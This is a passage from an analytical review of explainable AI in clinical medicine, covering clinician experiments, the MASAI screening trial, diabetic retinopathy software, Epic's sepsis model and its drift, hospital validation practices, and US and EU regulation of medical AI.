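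| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | Dermatologists, melanoma | +2.8 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, step-by-step argument against plain diagnosis | +7.2 |

Every estimate is positive, which is some evidence that explanations help on average. But the model's answers were also slightly better in the comparison with the largest gain, and neither experiment on radiologists found that explanations helped them resist the system's mistakes more than the output alone did. The gains seem to come mostly from clinicians accepting more correct outputs.

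Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects among radiologists with more and less experience, and specialists also benefited from the step-by-step argument. One might instead expect explanations to help beginners most, since experts can check an output without them. The title of Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, states a finding in line with that expectation.

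*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) also reports gains for both experts and non-experts. Twenty physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be brought under control, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They recognised more of the patients whose disease would be controlled, but also had slightly more false positives. The physicians saw the prediction and the explanation together, so the results don't show which of them helped.

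The word "correct" in Gaube and colleagues' title matters more than the physicians' expertise. If all the advice in an experiment is correct, a participant who follows it blindly gets a perfect score, so anything that makes her more likely to follow it will look like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice and acknowledges this as a limitation. In terms of the formula, such a study can show that $b$ fell but cannot measure $a$.

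*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a scoping review, found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior attitudes toward AI had more consistent effects than explainability did. Only five of the studies it reviewed measured performance, decisions and attitudes together. Without all three, researchers can see that a team did better or worse but may not know why.

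The kind of explanation also determines which mistakes a clinician could find. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists discussed several kinds of explanation for software that judges how far a cancer has spread. One let them check individual lesions but not how the software had turned those lesions into a stage. A heat map might therefore help a radiologist notice that the software had mistaken a rib crossing for a tumour, but not that it had misjudged how dangerous a correctly identified tumour was. The radiologists in the study most trusted the explanation closest to their own clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort to use.

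These findings suggest that explanations best help users catch errors when they make a specific claim that users can check against something other than the software. The factory workers could look at the circuit board, and the radiologist could compare the coloured patch with an earlier film, if she had one. The clinicians who saw colour on a patient's bones could also have checked the explanation, but only if they knew that bone density was irrelevant and thought to ask about it.

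Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large dermatology study whose participants mostly ignored the explanations. Making clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's output might help, and would keep the two opinions independent. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved diagnosis considerably when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all when they saw them afterwards. Early advice may help more when the software is right but make its errors harder to catch, so a fair comparison of the two approaches would have to include many wrong outputs.

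### When there is no time to check

An emergency team may have no time to check an explanation. Wabro argues in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* that explanations can contain errors that a doctor is unlikely to spot in a hurry. An explanation might then harm the patient by making a wrong output more convincing, and a well-designed black box could be the better choice. The argument draws on an ethical analysis and interviews with software engineers in computational cardiology, not on a trial comparing doctors with and without explanations.

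A little evidence points the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust generally matched the AI's competence. Three of these still reported some overreliance or related bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. None of the experiments in the table varied how much time clinicians had, so it is unclear how much a deadline changes the effect of an explanation.

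Wabro's argument applies to explanations that a doctor has to evaluate on the spot, but it doesn't count against preparing her beforehand. If an emergency doctor already knows that the software often raises false alarms after a particular operation, she can use that knowledge in a second, whereas she might need several minutes to interpret a list of SHAP values. A simple warning that the patient is unlike those in the test set might also be quick enough to use, provided somebody has tested its reliability.

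### From written cases to patients

All the experiments in the table used recorded images or written cases, which let researchers give everyone the same patients and control when the software was wrong. But people may behave differently in a test. In the lung-lesion experiment, radiologists reported lesions on between a fifth and a third of healthy films. If they did that at work, their hospitals would be overwhelmed with CT scans. They were probably more suspicious than usual because they knew the researchers wanted them to look for lesions, and a mistake had no consequences. Heat maps reduced these false alarms, but radiologists who raise far fewer false alarms in practice have less to gain from them.

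The radiologists also read the films in an online questionnaire with a zoom function, and 14% of the films contained a lesion. Senoner and colleagues say the study has high external validity because real radiologists did a realistic task. The participants and images were indeed more realistic than in many earlier experiments, but a radiologist at work can usually look up previous films, read the patient's notes or ask a colleague, any of which might expose an error that a heat map did not.

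A short experiment also gives clinicians little chance to learn. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) notes that users' trust falls quickly after a system makes errors and is often hard to restore. In a hospital, the radiologist could start ignoring a good system after a few memorable mistakes, or stop looking at the heat map after a long run of correct outputs. A single session of 20 or 50 cases is too short to observe either change.

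Simulation comes closer to ordinary clinical work. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They reviewed the data, examined a mannequin and told a person playing the bedside nurse how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give over the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were safe and others unsafe. The experiment tests whether doctors will act on bad advice while attending to other tasks. It can't show whether explanations reduce deaths or complications, because no real patients were treated.

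## Whether tested accuracy holds in the clinic, and who checks

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), radiologists in southwest Sweden used AI to screen women for breast cancer between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI's output influenced what happened to these patients. The trial's results are the best support so far for London's view that a rigorous test can justify relying on software whose reasoning nobody can follow.

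### A trial of 100,000 women

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, but readers were instructed to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

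| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the rate of these cancers, the trial's main outcome, in January 2026. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an AI procedure if the trial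 ruled out a 20% increase, which it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the count, but the trial cannot establish that AI lowers the rate.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other during screening and the two years after it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance aside, the other 65 were cancers that double reading would have found in a later round, or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade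 early cancers. Much longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer women will die.

About seven in ten examinations scored 7 or less. For these, the software gave a score without any marks, and one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two on the basis of that score alone. The trial supports doing this without a reason for each score. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support letting software clear mammograms by itself. The 342 examinations on which the software failed went back to standard care, and a hospital without that fallback would be using a different procedure from the trial's.

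In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists other limits. The researchers tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and they collected no data on ethnicity. Their radiologists had moderate to high experience. Results from routine screening elsewhere are similar, though they don't come from randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the detection rate in Germany was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and that the rate in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2.

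### A diagnosis without a specialist

Software that detects diabetic retinopathy goes further, because no doctor has to read the image. Retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't find and treat it early. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, so a test in an ordinary doctor's office could reach people who never see a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

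*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. Existing staff at ten US primary care sites photographed patients' eyes after four hours of training. Experienced photographers took separate, wider images, which an outside reading centre graded. The software correctly identified 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. Its adjusted sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists had reached sensitivities of 33% to 73% against the same grading scale.

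An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the comparison, since the reading centre could see disease outside the software's narrower images. Ordinary staff also took poorer photographs than professionals. A clinic that had relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 in every 100 cases instead of 13. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so it mattered that outsiders did the grading.

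Two later studies examined IDx-DR in ordinary use. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* covers 1,350 patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital.

| Setting | Patients with no result | Accuracy for the others |
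|---|---|---|
| US primary care trial | 4% | 87.2% sensitivity, 90.7% specificity |
| Routine practice | 15% | Two specialists agreed with all 795 findings of "no retinopathy" |
| German diabetes hospital | 37% | Severity right in 54.2%, too high in 41.0%, too low in 4.8% |

Hunfeld and colleagues used the software differently from the American staff, which may help explain the very poor German figures. They never dilated patients' pupils, whereas the American staff had to do so for about a quarter of theirs. They also allowed no second attempt once the images had gone to the software. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a result. Skill with the camera mattered too. On a medical student's first day, the software couldn't analyse the images of 46.9% of patients. This fell to zero by the fourth day, but rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days.

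Overestimating the disease is safer than missing it, as Hunfeld and colleagues point out, but it sends people to specialists unnecessarily. Showing the lesions behind each grade might let an ophthalmologist reject a wrong grade, but a clinic that uses autonomous software usually has no ophthalmologist on site.

Published accuracy figures often exclude patients who did not get a result. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites a review of 34 real-world studies in which retinopathy software had a pooled sensitivity of 94% on gradable images. If a quarter of patients had unreadable images and were not followed up, a screening programme with that sensitivity would detect only about 70% of cases, assuming disease was equally common among those patients. Cataracts and small pupils make images harder to read, and Chen and Chen note that both may be more common in groups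 that already have poor access to care.

Accuracy also depends on what the testers count as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test in which IDx-DR's sensitivity on the same Dutch patients was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model for chronic eye disease screening* reports that a different product, EyeArt, had a specificity of 54.0% in the English screening programme and 85.3% in an American study that used a different definition of disease.

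Some products have kept their accuracy in places with few specialists. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7% in Liberia, among patients with at least one gradable eye. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that another product, used at a public clinic in India, caught 78.9% of cases that needed referral but only 26.5% of cases of swelling at the centre of the retina. A buyer who saw only the referral figure would not suspect that the product missed most cases of this swelling.

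### Google's software in Thai clinics

The software that Theunissen and Browning describe as a burden to nurses was a retinopathy system that Google tested in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system and interviewed them at 11 clinics. Before the trial, patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their retinal photographs. The software was supposed to give them a result in minutes.

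Google had designed the software to reject images of doubtful quality, which is a sensible way to avoid wrong diagnoses. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, so many photographs came out too dim. A patient whose image the software rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the photograph looked healthy. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected it to cause the patients needless trouble.

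A per-decision explanation wouldn't have prevented any of this, because these patients received no diagnosis to explain. A message that the photograph was too dark would have been more useful, and IDx-DR gives its operators this kind of feedback. Somebody from Google could also have found the problem before launch by spending a morning in one of the clinics.

The later results are much better. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues tested the system at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity was 95.4%. The retina specialists who reviewed the images had almost the same specificity but a lower sensitivity, 84.8%. Chen and Chen add that the Thai programme needed digital records, a way of tracking patients and coordinated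 follow-up before it could use the software's results.

### Epic's sepsis model

The failure of the Epic Sepsis Model was harder to notice than the problem in Thailand, which the nurses could see. Epic supplied the model as part of its electronic health record software, and hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

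| | Figure |
|---|---|
| AUC that Epic claimed | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Share of all stays with an alert | 18% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 1,709 of 2,552 (67%) |

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. But changing the alert threshold could not have raised the AUC, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic or the hospital would have had to change the model itself to close the gap in AUC.

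The model was a form of logistic regression, which is normally easy to read, but doctors could not inspect it because Epic kept the formula private. Publishing it might have helped, because the model's inputs included doctors' own orders for antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on what doctors already suspected. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they stopped at the point where a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when they stopped before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

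If an alert's explanation had listed "antibiotics ordered", a doctor could have seen that the alert reflected her own suspicion of sepsis, as some alerts from Duke's Sepsis Watch may have done. An explanation would not have helped the two-thirds of sepsis patients whom the model missed, because there was no alert to explain.

The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before use. Local training may well make the model more accurate, but hospitals will then have different versions, so a hospital in Ohio could infer less than before about its own version from a good result in Michigan.

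### What an average hides

A model can do well in a hospital overall but badly for some patients. Suppose that 90% of lung cancer patients have their X-rays taken on fixed machines, where the software catches 92% of cancers, and 10% on portable machines, where it catches 62%. The software's overall sensitivity is 89%, so a vendor who advertised 90% would seem honest. But it misses nearly four in ten cancers on portable machines, which could endanger the sickest patients, who can't walk to the X-ray department.

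For decades, pulse oximeters have overestimated oxygen levels more often in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements from arterial blood. Among patients whose oximeter showed a fairly safe 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The cause was inadequate testing. The FDA's 2013 guidance accepted studies of as few as ten people, only two of whom needed to have dark skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed a minimum of 150 participants. Opacity was not the cause, since engineers understand how an oximeter works far better than anyone understands a deep neural network.

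The choice of what to predict can also harm one group. De Proost and Pozzi discuss an algorithm that US hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care, which referred Black patients less often than white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 and traced it to the algorithm's target. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill she was, but hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A faithful explanation of one patient's score might have listed her low past costs and looked reasonable. The researchers found the fault by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

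Even a careful trial can leave out the patients who would reveal such a problem. In the IDx-DR trial, 28% of the patients in the accuracy figures were Black, compared with 47% of the 73 whose results Abràmoff and colleagues couldn't fully analyse. The software may not have been the cause, because 40 of the 73 lacked a complete grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues state that the two groups did not differ significantly by race, and they found no effect of race on accuracy among the patients they fully analysed. Still, a clinic with many Black patients would have good reason to count its unreadable images by race.

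### How a hospital notices a decline

Even a model that passes a local test can go out of date, a problem engineers call drift. This can happen when the hospital starts seeing different patients, buys new scanners, records a diagnosis under another code or changes how it treats a disease. *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (Bender, Faraj and Bhardwaj, 2025) reviewed 108 articles and found reports of models that performed inconsistently outside the institutions where they were trained. Some of the articles called for validation over time as well as across hospitals.

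COVID-19 quickly caused drift in Epic's sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020. The number of alerts showed that something was wrong, whereas an explanation of each alert would probably have listed fever and fast breathing, which are good reasons to suspect sepsis.

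Counting alerts is the quickest way to detect drift because it doesn't require anyone to know the right diagnosis. Suppose the X-ray software reads 1,000 films a month and normally flags 116. Chance alone would rarely take the monthly count below 96 or above 136. If new X-ray machines raised the count to 170, staff would know within weeks that something had changed, but they couldn't tell from the count alone whether the change was in the software or the patients.

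A rise in missed cancers takes longer to detect. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would catch about 16 of the month's 20 cancers instead of 18. But even at 90%, it would catch 16 or fewer in about 13% of months, so staff would need many months of data to recognize the fall. They would also have to find the missed cancers, and some of those patients won't return until they are visibly ill. A hospital that follows up only the patients whom the software flags can work out how many flags are right, but not how many cancers the software missed, so it has to follow up a sample of the other patients too.

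When a change is predictable, it is better to test before making it. When the maker of IDx-DR paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye with less contrast, it paid for a new study at eight US primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system for diabetic retinal disease* describes the study's design. The researchers registered the design publicly, and the FDA advised on it. Chen and Chen recommend testing again after software updates and for each combination of software and camera.

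### Who does the checking

Many hospitals don't test the models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their electronic health record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

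The federal figures for 2024 are higher. They come from the same report that found predictive AI in 71% of hospitals. Among the hospitals using it, 82% reported checking it for accuracy, 74% reported checking it for bias, and 79% reported some monitoring after installation. Hospitals may have improved, or the difference may come from how answers were counted in the two analyses. Neither set of figures measures how good the checks were. A hospital that compared 5,000 predictions with later diagnoses and one that read through a few charts could both have reported checking accuracy.

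Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins, those in larger systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally. An obvious reason is that they have more money and staff, since testing can take a lot of work; Duke spent thousands of hours on Sepsis Watch. Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure accuracy precisely. One that takes 2,000 chest films a year might see 40 lung cancers. If the software caught 36 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 76% to 97%. Perhaps four of the 40 patients would have been X-rayed on a portable machine, far too few to estimate the software's sensitivity on those films separately. Small hospitals could pool their records with similar ones, or a regional body could test the software for them. Otherwise, clinics without specialists, which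 most need autonomous software, will be the least able to tell whether it works.

Hospitals can't count on the manufacturer's published evidence. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the manufacturers had reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. The summaries for 93 devices mentioned no testing at more than one site, and those for 59 gave no sample size. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) covered 692 devices and found that the documents for only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than the public summaries contain, but a hospital choosing between products can't see it.

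Commercial interests make this worse. STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had offered financial incentives to hospitals that adopted its predictive models, among other products. A hospital that is paid to use a model has less reason to look for evidence that it should stop. An outside check was possible only because the Michigan researchers needed nobody's permission to compare the model's scores with their own patients' records. A small hospital could do the same in principle, but without the model's formula it would have trouble working out why the scores were wrong.

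In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems, technology companies and others, published guidance on how hospitals should manage AI. They ask hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, to find out how vendors tested a product and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own, and to keep monitoring the product, more closely for riskier uses. They also want hospitals to report AI-related safety incidents confidentially to independent organizations, so that hospitals can learn from each other's mistakes.

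Many of these steps would produce information needed for the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning want. A hospital that had followed them with Epic's original model could have discovered the low AUC before Wong and colleagues did. But the guidance is voluntary, and hospitals that already test their models will find it easiest to adopt. The coalition's members include Microsoft and Google, which sell AI to hospitals and so have an interest in how demanding the standards become. Their engineers also know things about testing that a hospital committee doesn't, and excluding them would mean losing that knowledge. Publishing the test results would let people with no stake in the product check them, but neither the Joint Commission nor the coalition can force a vendor to publish them.

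## What the law requires, and who is liable

Governments can force vendors to disclose information that a voluntary scheme can only request, and the United States and the European Union have begun to do so. A law could require a reason for each output, information about the system, or proof that it performs well. Almost all the rules that cover the radiologist's software require information or proof. The patient's best legal claim to a reason comes from European data protection law, but it probably doesn't apply if the radiologist reads his film herself.

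### Explain the recommendation or become a device

In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation may decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from the law on medical devices if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
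- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a 2022 version, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the last condition, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the method, the training data and the validation results. This information describes the system and overlaps heavily with an institutional explanation. But the agency also wants the software to show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data, and thinks it helps if the clinician can see how the software's logic applied to that patient.

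One of the agency's examples shows how much this could require. A program reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the list. The FDA would still call the program a device because the doctor can't see which items in the record it used, how independent the test data were of the training data, or "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

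The last reason is close to a requirement to explain each decision, but a developer who can't meet it has not broken the law. The program is then regulated as a device, and the developer must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. In effect, American law lets developers of this kind of software choose between explaining its output and answering to a regulator for its performance.

The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong. The experiments on clinicians give little support for this. A program that displays its reasons clearly could therefore reach hospitals without any regulator checking its accuracy, and doctors might still follow its incorrect recommendations.

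The X-ray software cannot avoid being classed as a device by explaining its results, because anything that analyses a medical image is a device. The FDA also treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, and the models at Duke and Epic fit that description. It argues that a clinician facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an alert, and that automation bias grows when people have to act urgently. Much the same worry led Wabro to prefer a well-designed black box in emergencies.

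The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 text in one respect. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment recommendations. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The agency applies this policy to a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would be a device if it predicted heart trouble within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved its objection to urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth without changing its approach, and still hasn't said when a decision counts as urgent.

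### What a cleared device has to prove

The FDA requires more from some image software than the 510(k) route's usual proof that a device is equivalent to an older one. A 2020 regulation on medical image analyzers covers programs that mark possible lung nodules on X-rays. The maker must describe the algorithm and its limitations, and show by testing that readers perform better with the software than without it. The labelling must summarise the tests, including results for relevant subgroups.

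This requires proof of performance but not a reason for any output, although programs of this kind do mark suspicious spots. The proof can still be weak, because makers can test readers on recorded films instead of in ordinary work.

### Model cards for predictive tools

A different federal office, the US health department's health-IT office (ASTP/ONC), certifies electronic health record systems and regulates much of the predictive software inside them. Its HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified systems to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These cover what a tool is for, what data trained it, and how the developer tested its validity and fairness. A developer with no external test can say that none is available. Healthcare Dive reports that the requirement, which the Biden administration introduced in 2023, took effect at the start of 2025.

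People call this list a model card, and it resembles the one-page sheet Duke gave its staff. It describes the system but does not require a reason for each score or a minimum level of accuracy.

The same office now wants to abolish the model card requirements. Its HTI-5 proposal would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that one revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The change was still a proposal in late August 2026.

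The agency may be right that model cards rarely help a doctor treating a patient, but they are more useful to a hospital committee deciding whether to switch a tool on, especially in a small hospital that can't test the tool itself. Without the rule, many hospitals would depend on what their records system's supplier chose to tell them.

### What the European AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as with most diagnostic software. Bagave and colleagues list these duties, which include managing risks, using representative data, keeping records and maintaining appropriate accuracy.

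Article 13 comes closest to a rule on explanation. It requires a system to be transparent enough for the people who deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be unsafe, and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The maker of a black box could argue that this clause doesn't apply because the system has no such ability.

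Article 14 requires human oversight. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and choose to disregard it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require the maker to build one. These articles clearly require information about the system, but it is uncertain whether they require anything about each individual output. Blackman and Veerapen quote one legal argument that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, together with the draft Article 13, requires explainable AI in medicine, because patients must know a tool's "essential functions" before they can consent. They reply that nobody has settled whether a general description of the inputs, performance and training data would be enough.

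None of these duties binds the X-ray software yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The data and digital law part of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, a year later than planned, and 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage. A system already on the market by the relevant date can be exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes its design, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the Omnibus clarified this grace period.

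The Omnibus also left open how much of the Act will apply to medical devices. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move products such as devices to another section of the Act's list (IPN, *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, 2026). Most of the Act's duties would then have applied to devices only through changes to device law. The final text keeps devices in their original section, but limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements are limited. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time.

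### Device law and its pending revision

Until 2028, the radiologist in a European hospital depends mainly on the Medical Device Regulation. It requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence of performance and to keep collecting data after sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a risk class that requires outside assessment, and the class is higher when a wrong decision could do more harm.

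The European Commission proposed a revision of EU medical device law in December 2025, which the Parliament and Council are still considering. The medtech section of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that makers could rely on a wider range of evidence, including published literature and computer-based studies, and that some software would move to a lower risk class. Certificates would no longer expire every five years, and inspectors would audit makers once every two years. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) adds that the proposal would make device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices.

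The change of class could leave hospitals without an independent check of the evidence and without the information that Article 13 of the AI Act requires. A device in the lowest class usually needs no outside assessment, and without that requirement its software would also leave the Act's high-risk group. Lighter rules may be reasonable for software that does little harm when it is wrong, but someone has to judge correctly how much harm each kind of software could do.

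### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it does not apply to the man with the cough. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", whereas diagnostic devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I. Annex III includes software for triaging emergency patients, assessing eligibility for public healthcare services and pricing health insurance. IPN notes that some medical devices may also fall under Annex III, so a patient whom triage software ranked low could have a claim even if the software was also a medical device. The right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply.

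That patient could ask the hospital to explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The hospital might answer that the software ranked her low because her vital signs were normal, and that a nurse reviewed the ranking and agreed with it. This explains the decision in her case without having to reconstruct the network's computation, and it may suit patients better than a list of inputs. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) suggest questions that a patient could reasonably ask a doctor who had used AI, such as which alternatives the doctor considered, how good the AI is, and why the doctor did or didn't follow its advice. Existing explanation methods provide answers to few of these questions.

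The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a stronger right in fewer cases. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions, people can in some cases demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this information included a reason for the individual decision. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen pointed out that the GDPR mentions explaining an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble.

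The EU's Court of Justice largely answered them in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that Article 15 itself entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

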